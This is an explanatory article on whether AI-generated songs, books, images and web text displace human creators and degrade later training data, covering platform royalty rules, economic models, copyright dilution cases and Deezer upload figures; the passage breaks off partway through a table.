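# AI-generated content and human-made work: displacement in cultural markets and in training data

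## How AI-generated work reaches audiences and training corpora

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video from a written prompt. A generative model learns from a training corpus, a very large body of existing material made mostly by people. Since 2022, these models have made songs, illustrations, books, videos and web articles cheap to produce, and platforms now host large numbers of them alongside human-made work. Many musicians, illustrators and writers fear that this output takes their audience and their pay, and that people will create less as a result. It may also affect later models, because developers collect much of their training text from the open web, and a web full of machine output may give those models worse material to learn from.

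The disputes over displacement in cultural markets and in training data both depend on how AI-generated work reaches audiences and training corpora. This is clearest in music, because streaming services publish their rules.

### A song's route from prompt to payment

Suno, a song generator, can turn a prompt such as "slow piano for studying, light rain" into a finished recording. To reach Spotify or Apple Music, the song normally needs a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services and passes royalties back to the uploader. The blogger Boucher describes sending hundreds of Suno songs through the distributor DistroKid in about six weeks without seeing a field that asked about AI. DistroKid has since added one, which covers generated vocals, instruments, lyrics and composition but not pitch correction or AI-assisted mixing. According to a comparison by the newsletter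 stvdio, CD Baby refuses generative AI except for production jobs such as mixing, while TuneCore accepts it if human creation is "clear, provable and dominant". The distributor is the first company that can reject the song, but an uploader whom CD Baby rejects can go to DistroKid.

The streaming service then decides whether to keep the song in its catalogue, which requires knowing how it was made. Apple Music relies on the label or distributor to declare any use of AI and, according to the distributor LabelGrid, assumes there was none if they declare nothing. The French service Deezer runs its own detector. Tidal, a smaller service, has moved fastest. In June 2026, its policy was to accept wholly AI-generated tracks but label them and pay no royalties on them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. By late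 November, it had announced a ban from December 9 and the deletion of about 29 million tracks, as Landymore reported in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (2026).

Unknown acts depend on playlists and recommendation software to reach listeners, so a streaming service can make a track nearly invisible without deleting it. Deezer (2025) keeps all fully AI-generated songs out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Spotify took over 50 million AI and spam tracks out of recommendations in a year and removed over 75 million spam tracks from the platform altogether, according to company figures in *Spotify’s war on AI slop* (McNeal, 2026). It also puts a badge on profiles whose photorealistic artist appears to be AI-generated, and by default it does not recommend these "AI Personas". Spotify says the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how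 the music was made, so a real person who releases Suno songs under a real name and photograph would not get one.

Spotify and the other large services mostly pay from a pro-rata royalty pool, a fixed sum divided among rights holders in proportion to their share of all counted streams. Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue in royalties, about four-fifths of which is for recordings. An artist with 1% of a country's streams in a month brings in 1% of that month's recording royalties there. Because streams have no fixed price, each one earns a little less when the total number of streams rises and the pool does not.

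Streaming services can also intervene by deciding which streams earn royalties. Spotify pays no recording royalties on a track until it has had 1,000 streams in 12 months, and it pays nothing for plays it identifies as artificial. The threshold stops uploaders from collecting small sums on large numbers of rarely played tracks, but it does less against organised fraud. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) describes fraudsters who generate songs in bulk and have bots play each one a few thousand times, which is enough to pass Spotify's minimum but too few to look suspicious. Deezer applies its limit to the account instead of the track, paying a much lower royalty rate on a user's plays after the first 1,000.

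### A web page's route into a training corpus

Developers usually start with text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web and gives the copies away. They extract the main text of each page, filter out unwanted languages and spam sites, and delete duplicates. In *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus that draws on twelve years of crawls, removing exact duplicates cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Some developers then use another model to score the remaining pages; the criteria in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) include factual accuracy, coherence and information density. Finally, developers mix the web text with other sources. The main mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), a language model with openly documented training data, holds 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code and more. The JoyAI developers also add large amounts of synthetic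 data, so machine-made text can enter a corpus deliberately as well as accidentally.

It is hard to say how much AI-generated text enters training corpora by accident. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. A training corpus can differ a good deal from the crawlable web. The share of pages with such text was 11.6% on the most central, most linked-to sites and 27.5% on the least central, so a developer who favours well-known sites takes in less of this text.

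Filters catch much machine-made junk but not all of it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched the public corpus FineWeb for output from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages, and found one page. FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. In a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% of the archived maze pages survived. Fluent text from a language model is presumably harder to filter out than nonsense, so more of it probably survives. Researchers dispute whether this text harms later models through model collapse, in which models trained generation after generation on the output of earlier models lose rare content and then quality.

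### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted work

Visokay and colleagues' 24% figure includes both pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished and pages that no person wrote. Tidal's figures cover only "wholly" AI-generated tracks, which the company defined for 404 Media as tracks where generative AI made every component. Percentages like these are not directly comparable, so each should be reported with a note on whether it includes work that people made with AI help.

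In a fully AI-generated work, a generative model produces the content, and a person mainly writes prompts and selects outputs. In an AI-assisted work, a person makes a significant part, and a model supplies or alters another part.

If a songwriter writes the words and melody and has a model sing and play them, the song is still AI-assisted, because a tune and a lyric are a material part of a song. A detector that works on sound alone may well flag the track, since the model produced everything the listener hears. Under Tidal's definition, the track is not wholly AI-generated. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) reports that Bandcamp, a music shop, forbids music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", so it would probably refuse the track. Spotify avoids classifying the track as a whole by attaching credits only to single roles, such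 as vocals or lyrics.

A song is fully AI-generated if the model produced every note and word, even if someone spent a weekend rewriting prompts, generated 200 versions, kept the best and evened out its loudness. If that person recorded a new vocal over it, the song would become AI-assisted. In practice, the uploader often chooses the classification. The distributor ONErpm has artists choose among four classes on its upload form: entirely human, developed with AI assistance, partially generated and fully generated.

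### Uploads, consumption, income and output

Public debate conflates four quantities: the share of uploads that are AI-generated, the share of consumption (plays, views, reads or purchases) that goes to AI-generated works, human creators' income, and how much new work those creators continue to make. Headlines focus on the share of uploads, which can be a poor guide to the other three. The Next Web (2026) reported that fully AI-generated tracks make up over half of uploads to Deezer but 1% to 3% of streams. Tidal says that 96% of AI-generated songs get no plays.

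AI-generated music can make up a large share of a streaming service's uploads but a tiny share of its streams. For example, a hypothetical service has a royalty pool of $10 million a year and 1 billion streams, so each stream earns one cent. In one year, people upload 1 million human-made tracks and 1 million AI-generated ones, so AI tracks are 50% of uploads. Listeners ignore nearly all the AI tracks, which get 2 million streams, or 0.2% of the total. Human creators receive $9.98 million instead of $10 million. Few of them notice the difference, and they upload 1 million tracks again the next year.

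Now suppose that only 50,000 AI tracks arrive, less than 5% of uploads, but that all of them are background music for studying and sleeping. They get 30 million streams, 3% of the total, and all of these come from 1,000 human musicians who used to have 100 million streams between them. Those musicians' average income from the service drops from $1,000 a year to $700, while every other musician earns the same as before. The loss across all human creators is 3%, which researchers could easily miss if they looked only at averages.

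Creators' incomes can also fall when people consume hardly any AI work. A client who could generate a picture for almost nothing may still buy one from an illustrator, but offer less for it. Bots can take money from a royalty pool even if no listeners change their habits, provided the streaming service fails to detect them.

Each kind of platform intervention mainly affects one of these quantities. A ban on AI-generated tracks lowers their share of uploads, but deleting a track that nobody plays returns no money to anyone. Ranking rules change consumption, and payment rules change income. Platforms affect output only indirectly, by influencing what creators decide is still worth making.

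### Displacement, crowding out, dilution and market expansion

Displacement is a loss of audience, income or output by human creators that would not have happened without AI-generated work. A musician whose royalties fell after 2022 was not necessarily displaced, because the cause may have been competition from other musicians, a change in taste or a smaller royalty pool. The background musicians in the invented example were displaced, because the arrival of the AI tracks was the only change.

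Crowding out is displacement on the supply side, in which human creators produce less or leave the market. If 200 of the 1,000 background musicians stop recording because of the lost $300, AI-generated work has crowded them out. This may happen years after the loss of income, or not at all among people who have other jobs and record for pleasure.

Dilution is a fall in what the average work earns because the number of works grows faster than the audience or the revenue. It can occur with almost no displacement. In the 50% example, 2 million tracks share $10 million, so the average track earns $5 instead of the $10 it would have earned without the AI tracks, but the average human-made track still earns $9.98. Streaming companies use the word differently. When Deezer writes that it does not want AI tracks to "dilute the royalty pool", it means displacement, with money going to those tracks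 instead of to other rights holders.

Market expansion is growth in total consumption that the new works cause, as opposed to consumption that they take from existing ones. Suppose the 30 million background streams came from people who would otherwise have listened to nothing. Human musicians would lose no listeners, but the $10 million would now have to cover 1.03 billion streams. Each stream would pay about 0.97 cents, and every human musician on the service would earn 2.9% less. The loss disappears only if the extra listening brings in 3% more revenue. Spotify argues that heavier listening generally does pay for itself, since people who stream little are more likely to cancel their subscriptions. That argument does not establish whether AI-generated tracks keep anyone subscribed. Bookshops do not have this problem because each book is sold at its own price, so an extra sale of one takes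 no money from the others.

### Difference-in-differences

Measuring displacement means comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI-generated work, but nobody can observe the second. Difference-in-differences estimates an effect by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose an online picture marketplace starts accepting AI-generated images, which compete directly with illustrators but hardly at all with photographers of local news events. The invented numbers below are average monthly sales per seller.

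| | Before AI images | After AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrators (exposed) | 100 | 90 |
| News photographers (less exposed) | 80 | 85 |

Illustrators' monthly sales fell from 100 to 90 while photographers' rose from 80 to 85, presumably because the whole marketplace was growing. If illustrators had also gained 5 sales, they would have reached 105, so the estimated effect is (90 − 100) − (85 − 80) = −15 sales a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would give −10. Comparing the two groups only after the change would make illustrators look better off.

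The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI images. Researchers cannot test that directly, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. The AI images can also affect the comparison group. If many illustrators switch to news photography, the photographers' average drops and the estimate is too small. If the AI images attract new customers who also buy photographs, part of the photographers' gain is due to AI, and subtracting it overstates the illustrators' loss.

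## The case that AI-generated work displaces human creators and degrades future data

Many musicians, collecting societies (which gather royalties for songwriters and other authors) and legal scholars think that AI-generated work will leave human creators worse off. Some researchers add that later AI models will suffer too. Few people defend every step, but the steps fit together into one argument:

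1. AI-generated works are substitutes for human ones, so people who consume more of the first consume less of the second.
2. Adding another AI-generated work costs almost nothing.
3. Audiences' time and money grow more slowly than the number of works.
4. The average human work therefore earns less.
5. Some people respond by creating less or giving up.
6. Later models learn from a training corpus with less new human work and more machine output, and they get worse.

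### From cheap songs to worse models

An AI-generated song can substitute for a better human one if it serves the same purpose, such as filling a study playlist. Gust Moons, who works in artist management and for record labels, makes this case in Hypebot's *Mark My Words* (2026). Moons argues that a synthesizer still needs a musician, but a tool that writes, performs and produces a whole track is "doing the artist's job". Such tools let one person finish 20 or 50 tracks in a day, far more than any audience has asked for. Moons wants fully AI-generated tracks to earn no royalties.

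When Universal Music Group withdrew its songs from TikTok in 2024, it complained that the large number of AI-made tracks there was reducing human musicians' share of the royalties. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and colleagues make a similar argument about self-published fiction on Amazon.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, turned most of the argument into mathematics. The authors, four computer scientists and an economist, start from the Tullock contest, an economic model in which each contestant's chance of a prize equals their share of everyone's effort. Here the prize is attention. Let s be all the content that people make on a topic, counting both quantity and quality. The AI learns from this content, and its own output is

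a × s^b

where a measures how efficiently it uses data. The exponent b lies between 0 and 1, so if b is below 1, doubling the human content less than doubles the AI's output. A person who makes x units of content gets this share of the attention:

x / (s + a × s^b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that audiences have 1,000 hours to spend, and that people keep creating as long as each unit of content attracts at least 10 hours. Before AI, people make 100 units and each gets exactly 10 hours. A generator with a = 10 and b = 0.5 then adds 10 × √100 = 100 units, so each unit gets only 5 hours and people start to leave. As they leave, the generator has less to train on, and its output shrinks too, but more slowly than theirs. People stop leaving when they make about 38 units and the generator makes about 62, because each unit then gets 10 hours again. By then, people have lost 62% of their audience,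 and the generator produces 38% less than at first.

Yao and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that people competing with a separate AI creator reach exactly one equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing how much they make. The proof requires AI output to respond to human content at least as strongly as the total audience does. But the invented example also has such an equilibrium, so a market can be stable even when people have lost most of their audience. The model best fits platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, where people post often and put little effort into each item. Yao and colleagues warn that it may not suit the arts.

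The model covers only one of the two ways a corpus could get worse, which is the loss of good human creators. If AI drives them out, the authors write, a decline in the quality of its output "is inevitable". The other is model collapse, which could happen even if people created as much as before, because machine output would make up more of what developers collect. The authors' model excludes this by assuming that the AI learns only from human work.

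### The CISAC forecast

In December 2024, CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies that represents over 5 million creators, released a study it had commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), 24% of music creators' revenues and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. The study projects that the market for AI-generated music and audiovisual content will grow from €3 billion to €64 billion over the same period.

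PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) forecasts how much of each market AI-generated works will take, among consumers and businesses, and then estimates how much of creators' revenue those works will replace. CISAC attributes the growth of AI-generated works to better models, more people making content online, a taste for passive and personalised consumption, and the use of AI by established distributors. The study forecasts that AI-generated music will reach a value equal to about 60% of the revenues of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks for uses such as videos and adverts.

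PMP forecasts that music creators will lose €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years. If €4 billion is 24% of their revenues, PMP must have expected them to earn about €17 billion in 2028 without generative AI. Because the 24% is a share of that hypothetical income rather than of their 2024 earnings, the forecast could be right even if their income rises between 2024 and 2028. Some supporters missed this distinction. Directors UK's *CISAC publishes global study on the impact of generative AI* (2024) makes the stronger claim that creators could lose much of their "current income".

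The forecast is weak evidence for displacement because it assumes that AI-generated works replace human ones and then calculates the cost. It also assumes that "current conditions" will continue, so new licensing deals or payment rules could make it wrong. CISAC was not a neutral client either, since it says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies".

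### Market dilution in US copyright law

Authors, publishers and news organisations have sued AI companies in the United States for training models on their work without permission. The companies' main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some unauthorised copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours a defendant whose use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new and has a different purpose.

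The displacement argument enters the law through the fourth factor. Courts normally ask whether the defendant's product is a substitute for the work it copied. A pirated novel is a substitute, but a chatbot that never reproduces the novel is not. The theory of market dilution holds that training can still harm the novelist, because it lets people generate huge numbers of competing novels, none of which infringes copyright. Despite its name, the theory needs evidence of displacement, because the fourth factor concerns the market for the copied work. A drop in the average book's earnings would not be enough, since thousands of unsold AI-generated books could lower the average without taking sales from that work.

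The US Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory in a May 2025 report on AI training. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), the Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but thought the "speed and scale" of AI production justified it. A month later, a federal judge in California gave the theory its best-known defence in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Chhabria, 2025), a suit by Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors whose books Meta had used to train its language models. Chhabria held that copyright law is meant above all to preserve people's incentive to create, and that harm to the market matters more than the purpose of the copying. He predicted that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor" (quoted in Mass Law Blog). Developers who lost could usually pay for a licence rather than stop training.

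Meta still won the case. Chhabria found its use highly transformative, and the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Winters and Mechling (2025) note that with any such evidence they would have survived summary judgment, a ruling that a judge makes without a trial. The decision therefore provides little evidence about whether AI-generated books reduce the sales of human ones. Later plaintiffs can learn from it what evidence they need, although that evidence may be hard to produce. Mass Law Blog expects judges to face rival experts who disagree about how similar and how numerous the AI works must be, and over what period.

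Days earlier, another judge in the same district had rejected the theory. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will go on to produce competing works. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria accused him of "brushing aside concerns" about the market, the law firm Fross Zelnick reports. The judges disagree about whether scale matters. A school cannot produce thousands of novels in an afternoon, and Chhabria thinks that difference could destroy the market. Alsup's fair use ruling covered training but not Anthropic's library of pirated books, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). The piracy claims led to one of the largest settlements in US copyright history, according to *Training on Trial* (2026).

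Not all authors' organisations support the dilution theory. In *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Authors Alliance objects that the theory departs from the Supreme Court's 1994 ruling in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose, under which only market substitution counts. The pro-copyright blog Copyhype calls the theory a "reasonable calibration of a purposefully flexible doctrine to a novel technology".

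### Dilution in the courts since 2025

The next important test is in New York, where The New York Times, book authors and others are suing OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Justice has sided with the company on training. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that Chhabria wrongly treated training and output as a single use. In its view, training cannot replace a book because it shows nothing to the public. Output can, but only if it closely resembles the parts of a work that copyright protects, which do not include its genre. The filing cites Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It claims that, by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money for everything she published.

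The Didion example does not address scale, since she was one writer working at a human pace. But the department's main argument is legal rather than economic. Copyright does not protect authors from competition in general, so a novelist could lose half her readers to AI-generated books and still have no claim. The department also calls the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare", so two federal bodies now openly disagree.

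Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither side in the case but rejects the dilution argument. He argues that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms" because a flood of AI works may hurt novelists as a group, while copyright belongs to individual authors. He accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" might count in some circumstances. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders and supports the plaintiffs, argues that a market for training licences already exists and that courts can recognise harm to it. This would give authors a way to win without proving that AI-generated books took their readers. The motions for summary judgment were still pending in late October 2026.

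The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on material that copied 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of legal points, from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Some law firms had already switched from Westlaw to Ross. The case did not test dilution, because Ross's software generated no new text and the harm was ordinary substitution of one product for another. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning applies more widely. It would most plausibly apply to a chatbot that competes with the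 service whose material trained it.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. At one hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the company's fair use defence (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another that month, she called its arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

### Whether lower earnings make people stop

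The weakest premise is that people who earn less will create less. Many already write, draw or record for little or no money, and a fall in royalties gives them no obvious reason to stop. If most of them carry on, AI-generated work could still cost creators much of their income, but there would be enough new human work to train later models. In the mathematical model of Yao and colleagues, each person who leaves also frees some attention for those who stay, which slows further departures.

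Defenders reply that professionals are the people at risk. Moons writes in Hypebot that "my rent, my food and my career" have all come from music, and someone in that position cannot treat royalties as a bonus. Copyright law also relies on the idea that income matters to creators. Chhabria reasons that copying which greatly reduces what authors can earn also greatly reduces their incentive to create. He was applying a legal principle, however, and did not measure how authors respond. Contributors to the photo site Unsplash uploaded less after it released some of their pictures for AI training, but they may have been reacting to the use of their work rather than to competition from AI.

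Losing professionals could also harm training data out of proportion to their number. Amateurs might keep the total amount of human text steady even if fewer people spent years on a book. Chhabria found that models need coherent, reasonably high-quality writing to produce good text, and that books supply it.

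## The case that it adds more than it takes, and the view that platforms decide

According to the displacement argument, each extra work is a loss for the people who make other works. Some economists reply that cheaper creation usually leaves audiences better off, because it produces good works that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Other critics of the argument think that hardly anyone consumes AI-generated works, so the serious harm comes from fraud. A third view is that the outcome depends on which works platforms admit, recommend and pay for.

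### The precedent of digital distribution

Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, has studied what happened when music, films and books went digital. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) report in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* that worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by 70% after 1999, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 because recording and distribution had become cheap. Waldfogel (2017) takes a similarly favourable view of other media in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*. In books, Amazon's Kindle let authors publish without a publisher's approval. Waldfogel (2022) reports in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* that by 2012, over a tenth of the titles on USA Today's weekly list of 150 bestsellers were originally self-published,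 and in romance the share was over 40%.

Aguiar and Waldfogel explain these successes by how badly record labels, like film studios, predict demand. When releasing a song costs less, more songs come out, and some of the extra ones turn out to be hits. If labels could foresee every song's appeal, they would already have released the best ones, and lower costs would only add songs less appealing than any existing release. Using 2011 sales data, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that tripling the number of new songs gave listeners nearly 20 times as much consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) as it would have with perfect foresight.

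People who hold the expansion view see generative AI as another technology that makes creative work cheaper to produce. Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, argues this from experience of playing in several bands. A song is changed to suit a guitarist who wants to show off and a singer who cannot manage the melody, and then to suit budgets, managers and labels. Geudens thinks these compromises usually take a song away from its writer's original idea, and that AI lets the writer avoid them.

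Digital distribution is an imperfect precedent because it brought more songs to market but did not create them. AI may change the average quality of new works as well as their number, so a model of its effects has to allow for both.

### The entry model

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) sets out such a model for books. Each new book has a quality, δ, defined as its appeal to buyers rather than its literary merit. Nobody knows δ before publication, so the model treats it as a random draw from a normal distribution. AI can change the number of new books and the mean of that distribution.

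Suppose authors used to publish 1,000 titles, with quality normally distributed around a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The 100th best title was at the bottom of the top 10%, so its quality was about 1.28. With AI, authors publish 5,000 titles and the mean drops to −0.5, while the standard deviation stays the same. The 100th best is now at the bottom of the top 2%, which starts 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, so its quality is about 2.05 − 0.5 = 1.55.

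| Quality | 1,000 titles, mean 0 | 5,000 titles, mean −0.5 | 5,000 titles, mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average title | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 500th best | 0 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.38 | 1.88 |

In the middle column, the average book is worse, but about 187 titles are at least as good as the 100th best was before. The quality of the 10th best hardly changes, so someone who reads only the biggest hits would notice little difference. Reimers and Waldfogel find roughly this pattern on Amazon, where books improved outside the top 200 in each category and month but not within it.

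If the mean falls to −1, the 100th best book drops to 1.05. Adding books cannot cause that alone, because if the original 1,000 titles were all still there and just as good, at least 100 titles would still reach 1.28. In the last column only about 56 do, so at least 44 good books must have disappeared or become worse, perhaps because their authors gave up or used AI to do the writing. In this model, readers can lose good books only if AI also affects what human authors produce.

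To put a value on the whole set of titles, Reimers and Waldfogel start from a standard model of consumer choice in which consumer surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where the sum runs over all titles. Since e^δ is always positive, each extra title adds something, though a very bad one adds almost nothing. With a mean of −1, the sum rises from about 1,650 to about 3,030, so the formula counts readers as better off even though the best 100 titles are worse at every rank. For their estimates, Reimers and Waldfogel use a more realistic version in which books compete more closely with each other than with other pastimes. That version gives the best titles more weight, and with the authors' figure for how closely books compete, readers in the last column end up slightly worse off. For the actual market, the latest version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*,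 concludes that AI books have raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

### Variation, searching and authors' income

The entry model relies on AI-generated books varying a lot in quality. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin doubt that they do in *The Economics of Book Slop*, a Justified Posteriors podcast episode about the paper. Fradkin suggests that AI may make it easier to write a good enough book but produce fewer outstanding ones, because it makes books more alike. Suppose 4,000 AI titles with a mean of −0.5 join the original 1,000. If their standard deviation is 1, about 150 of them beat 1.28. If it is 0.5, probably none or one does, and readers gain almost nothing from the new books.

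The model also assumes that readers can ignore bad books without spending time or money on them. Before AI, a reader who picked titles at random would have needed about 10 tries to find one with a quality of at least 1.28. In the market with 5,000 titles and a mean of −0.5, it takes about 27. Few people choose books at random, but somebody has to read the new ones before reviews and sales ranks can help anyone else. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, an earlier study of music, states that consumers may find more appealing choices "if they can sift through the offerings". Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that consumers could, citing the growing share of bestsellers from independent labels and new artists. This is good evidence about the 2000s, but weaker evidence about a market in which one person can publish hundreds of titles a year.

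Consumer surplus measures only what readers gain, so its most important omission for the displacement debate is authors' income. Suppose readers spend a fixed total of $100,000 on books with a quality of at least 1.28, and the number of such books rises from 100 to 187. Readers then have far more good books to choose from, but average earnings per book fall from $1,000 to about $535.

Something similar may have happened with digitization. Waldfogel found that the total earnings of creative workers rose while average earnings per worker fell, although part of that fall may reflect a change in who was doing the work. The average human work could therefore earn less even if the expansion view is right. On that view, audiences can still gain, and some of the people sharing the money are creators who could not have entered the market before.

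### The view that almost nobody is listening

According to the no-audience view, both sides overestimate how much AI-generated work matters. On Deezer, for example, fully AI-generated songs get only 1% to 3% of streams. The January 2026 version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper mentions one author with 456 titles, which readers had rated 37 times in all. Other musicians lose money to fake plays but not to unplayed songs, so people who hold this view want platforms to concentrate on fraud.

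Geudens recommends much the same remedy, though he thinks some AI music deserves an audience. If people skip a song after seven seconds, the recommendation software should bury it. If someone manipulates streams, the platform should stop paying them, and it should treat an account that uploads 10,000 near-identical tracks as a spammer. A platform can apply all of these rules without knowing whether a model made the music.

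The claim about fraud is sound but limited, and the claim about audiences is less secure. Chakrabarty and colleagues used sales records for 14,419 self-published novels to test the assumption that buyers ignore AI-generated books. They found that books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue but still reached "commercial scale". A low overall share can also hide a large loss in one genre, such as background music.

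Deezer also keeps fully AI-generated songs out of its recommendations, so its 1% to 3% figure measures how much people listen to music that the service does not promote. The share could be much higher elsewhere, especially since 97% of participants in a Deezer survey of 9,000 people, which Geudens cites, failed to tell AI-generated songs from human ones in a blind test. If so, the audience is small partly because Deezer chose not to recommend these songs.

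### The view that platforms decide

In the market with 5,000 titles and a mean of −0.5, whether readers benefit depends on how a shop displays the same books. If it shows them the best 100 titles, they get better books than before, and the other 4,900 do little harm. Readers have to search almost three times as long for a good book if the shop shows titles at random.

Marketing professor Tianxin Zou and co-authors Zijun Shi and Yue Wu studied this kind of congestion in a paper for the Journal of Marketing Research. According to the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* (2026), they modeled a content market as AI tools improve from low quality to expert level. In the model, middling AI content hurts both consumers and professional creators. Novices post so much of it that, in Zou's words, it "congests the recommendation systems",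 and people struggle to find anything worth their time. If the tools get good enough, consumers see better content, and professionals can use AI to improve work that was already good.

Viewers and professionals can both lose when novices use AI to post more videos. Suppose a video platform has 100 professional videos and 100 by novices, and shows them at random. Viewers want professional work and leave if their first five videos include none. At first, 97% of viewers find some. Novices then use AI to post another 800 middling videos, so only one video in ten is professional, and 41% of viewers find one. The rest leave disappointed, and the professionals never reach them. Labels would fix this by letting viewers go straight to the professional videos. Zou recommends labelling AI-generated content for the same reason.

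The model's optimistic half is harder to accept as a forecast for human creators. Professionals benefit if they adopt AI and their audiences do not mind, and Zou advises them to watch how audiences react. An illustrator who refuses to use AI, or whose customers dislike it, may face better competitors without sharing the benefit.

The amount of AI content also matters in other models. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), total welfare rises with AI expansion up to a point and then falls. The paper concludes that governance should shift from regulating inputs to managing congestion in the output. Amazon's limit on how many books an author can upload per day is a simple example. In *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024), which simulates a platform with human and AI-generated content, adding AI creators also helps at first but then oversaturates the market.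 These theoretical results show that a turning point can exist, but not whether Amazon or YouTube has passed it.

People who agree that platforms matter still disagree about what platforms should do. Geudens objects to Spotify's decision not to recommend "AI Personas" by default, which he thinks protects "a production class instead of listener taste". In his view, people who need a label before they dislike a song are not judging its quality. He would rank music by whether listeners skip it, save it or search for it. But a platform can use skips to rank a song only after people have heard it, and the more songs there are, the fewer trial plays each newcomer can get, human or not. Ranking by skips could also favour bland study music, which few people bother to skip and AI can easily supply.

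Platforms' control is also limited. No ranking rule helps an illustrator whose former client now generates pictures at home, and a music service or bookshop cannot decide what AI developers copy from the rest of the web.

### The questions in dispute

Hardly anyone denies that AI has greatly increased the number of works on offer. The disagreements are about what follows:

1. Do people listen to AI-generated music, or do bots account for many of its plays? If people do listen, which musicians lose royalties?
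2. Do human artists sell or post fewer pictures once AI images arrive? The expansion view can accept that they do, as long as buyers gain more than artists lose.
3. Do the extra books include enough good ones to benefit readers, and do they take sales from human authors? The entry model addresses only the first part.
4. How much of the video and web text that people actually see is AI-generated? The no-audience view predicts that the share is far lower than the share of uploads.
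5. Do human creators go on supplying new work when they earn less from it? The displacement argument needs a good number of them to stop.
6. Do models get worse when they train on a web that mixes human and machine text? The no-audience defence does not help here, since a crawler can copy a page that nobody reads.
7. Can detectors identify AI-generated work reliably, and do labels change what people choose? Zou's remedy needs both.
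8. Can rules on ranking, admission and payment protect human creators' income without hiding works that audiences would enjoy?

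## Music: many uploads and little listening

Figures from Deezer and Apple Music show that AI-generated tracks make up a large share of uploads to each service and a tiny share of listening, as the no-audience view predicts. But bots generate many of the plays, and Deezer keeps the tracks out of its recommendations, which makes the low share of listening harder to interpret.

### Uploads and streams

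When Deezer started running its detector in January 2025, it found about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By June 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days AI tracks made up over half of all new music, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The rounded figures in between come from McEvoy, Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). The last column below is total uploads minus the AI tracks.

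| | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
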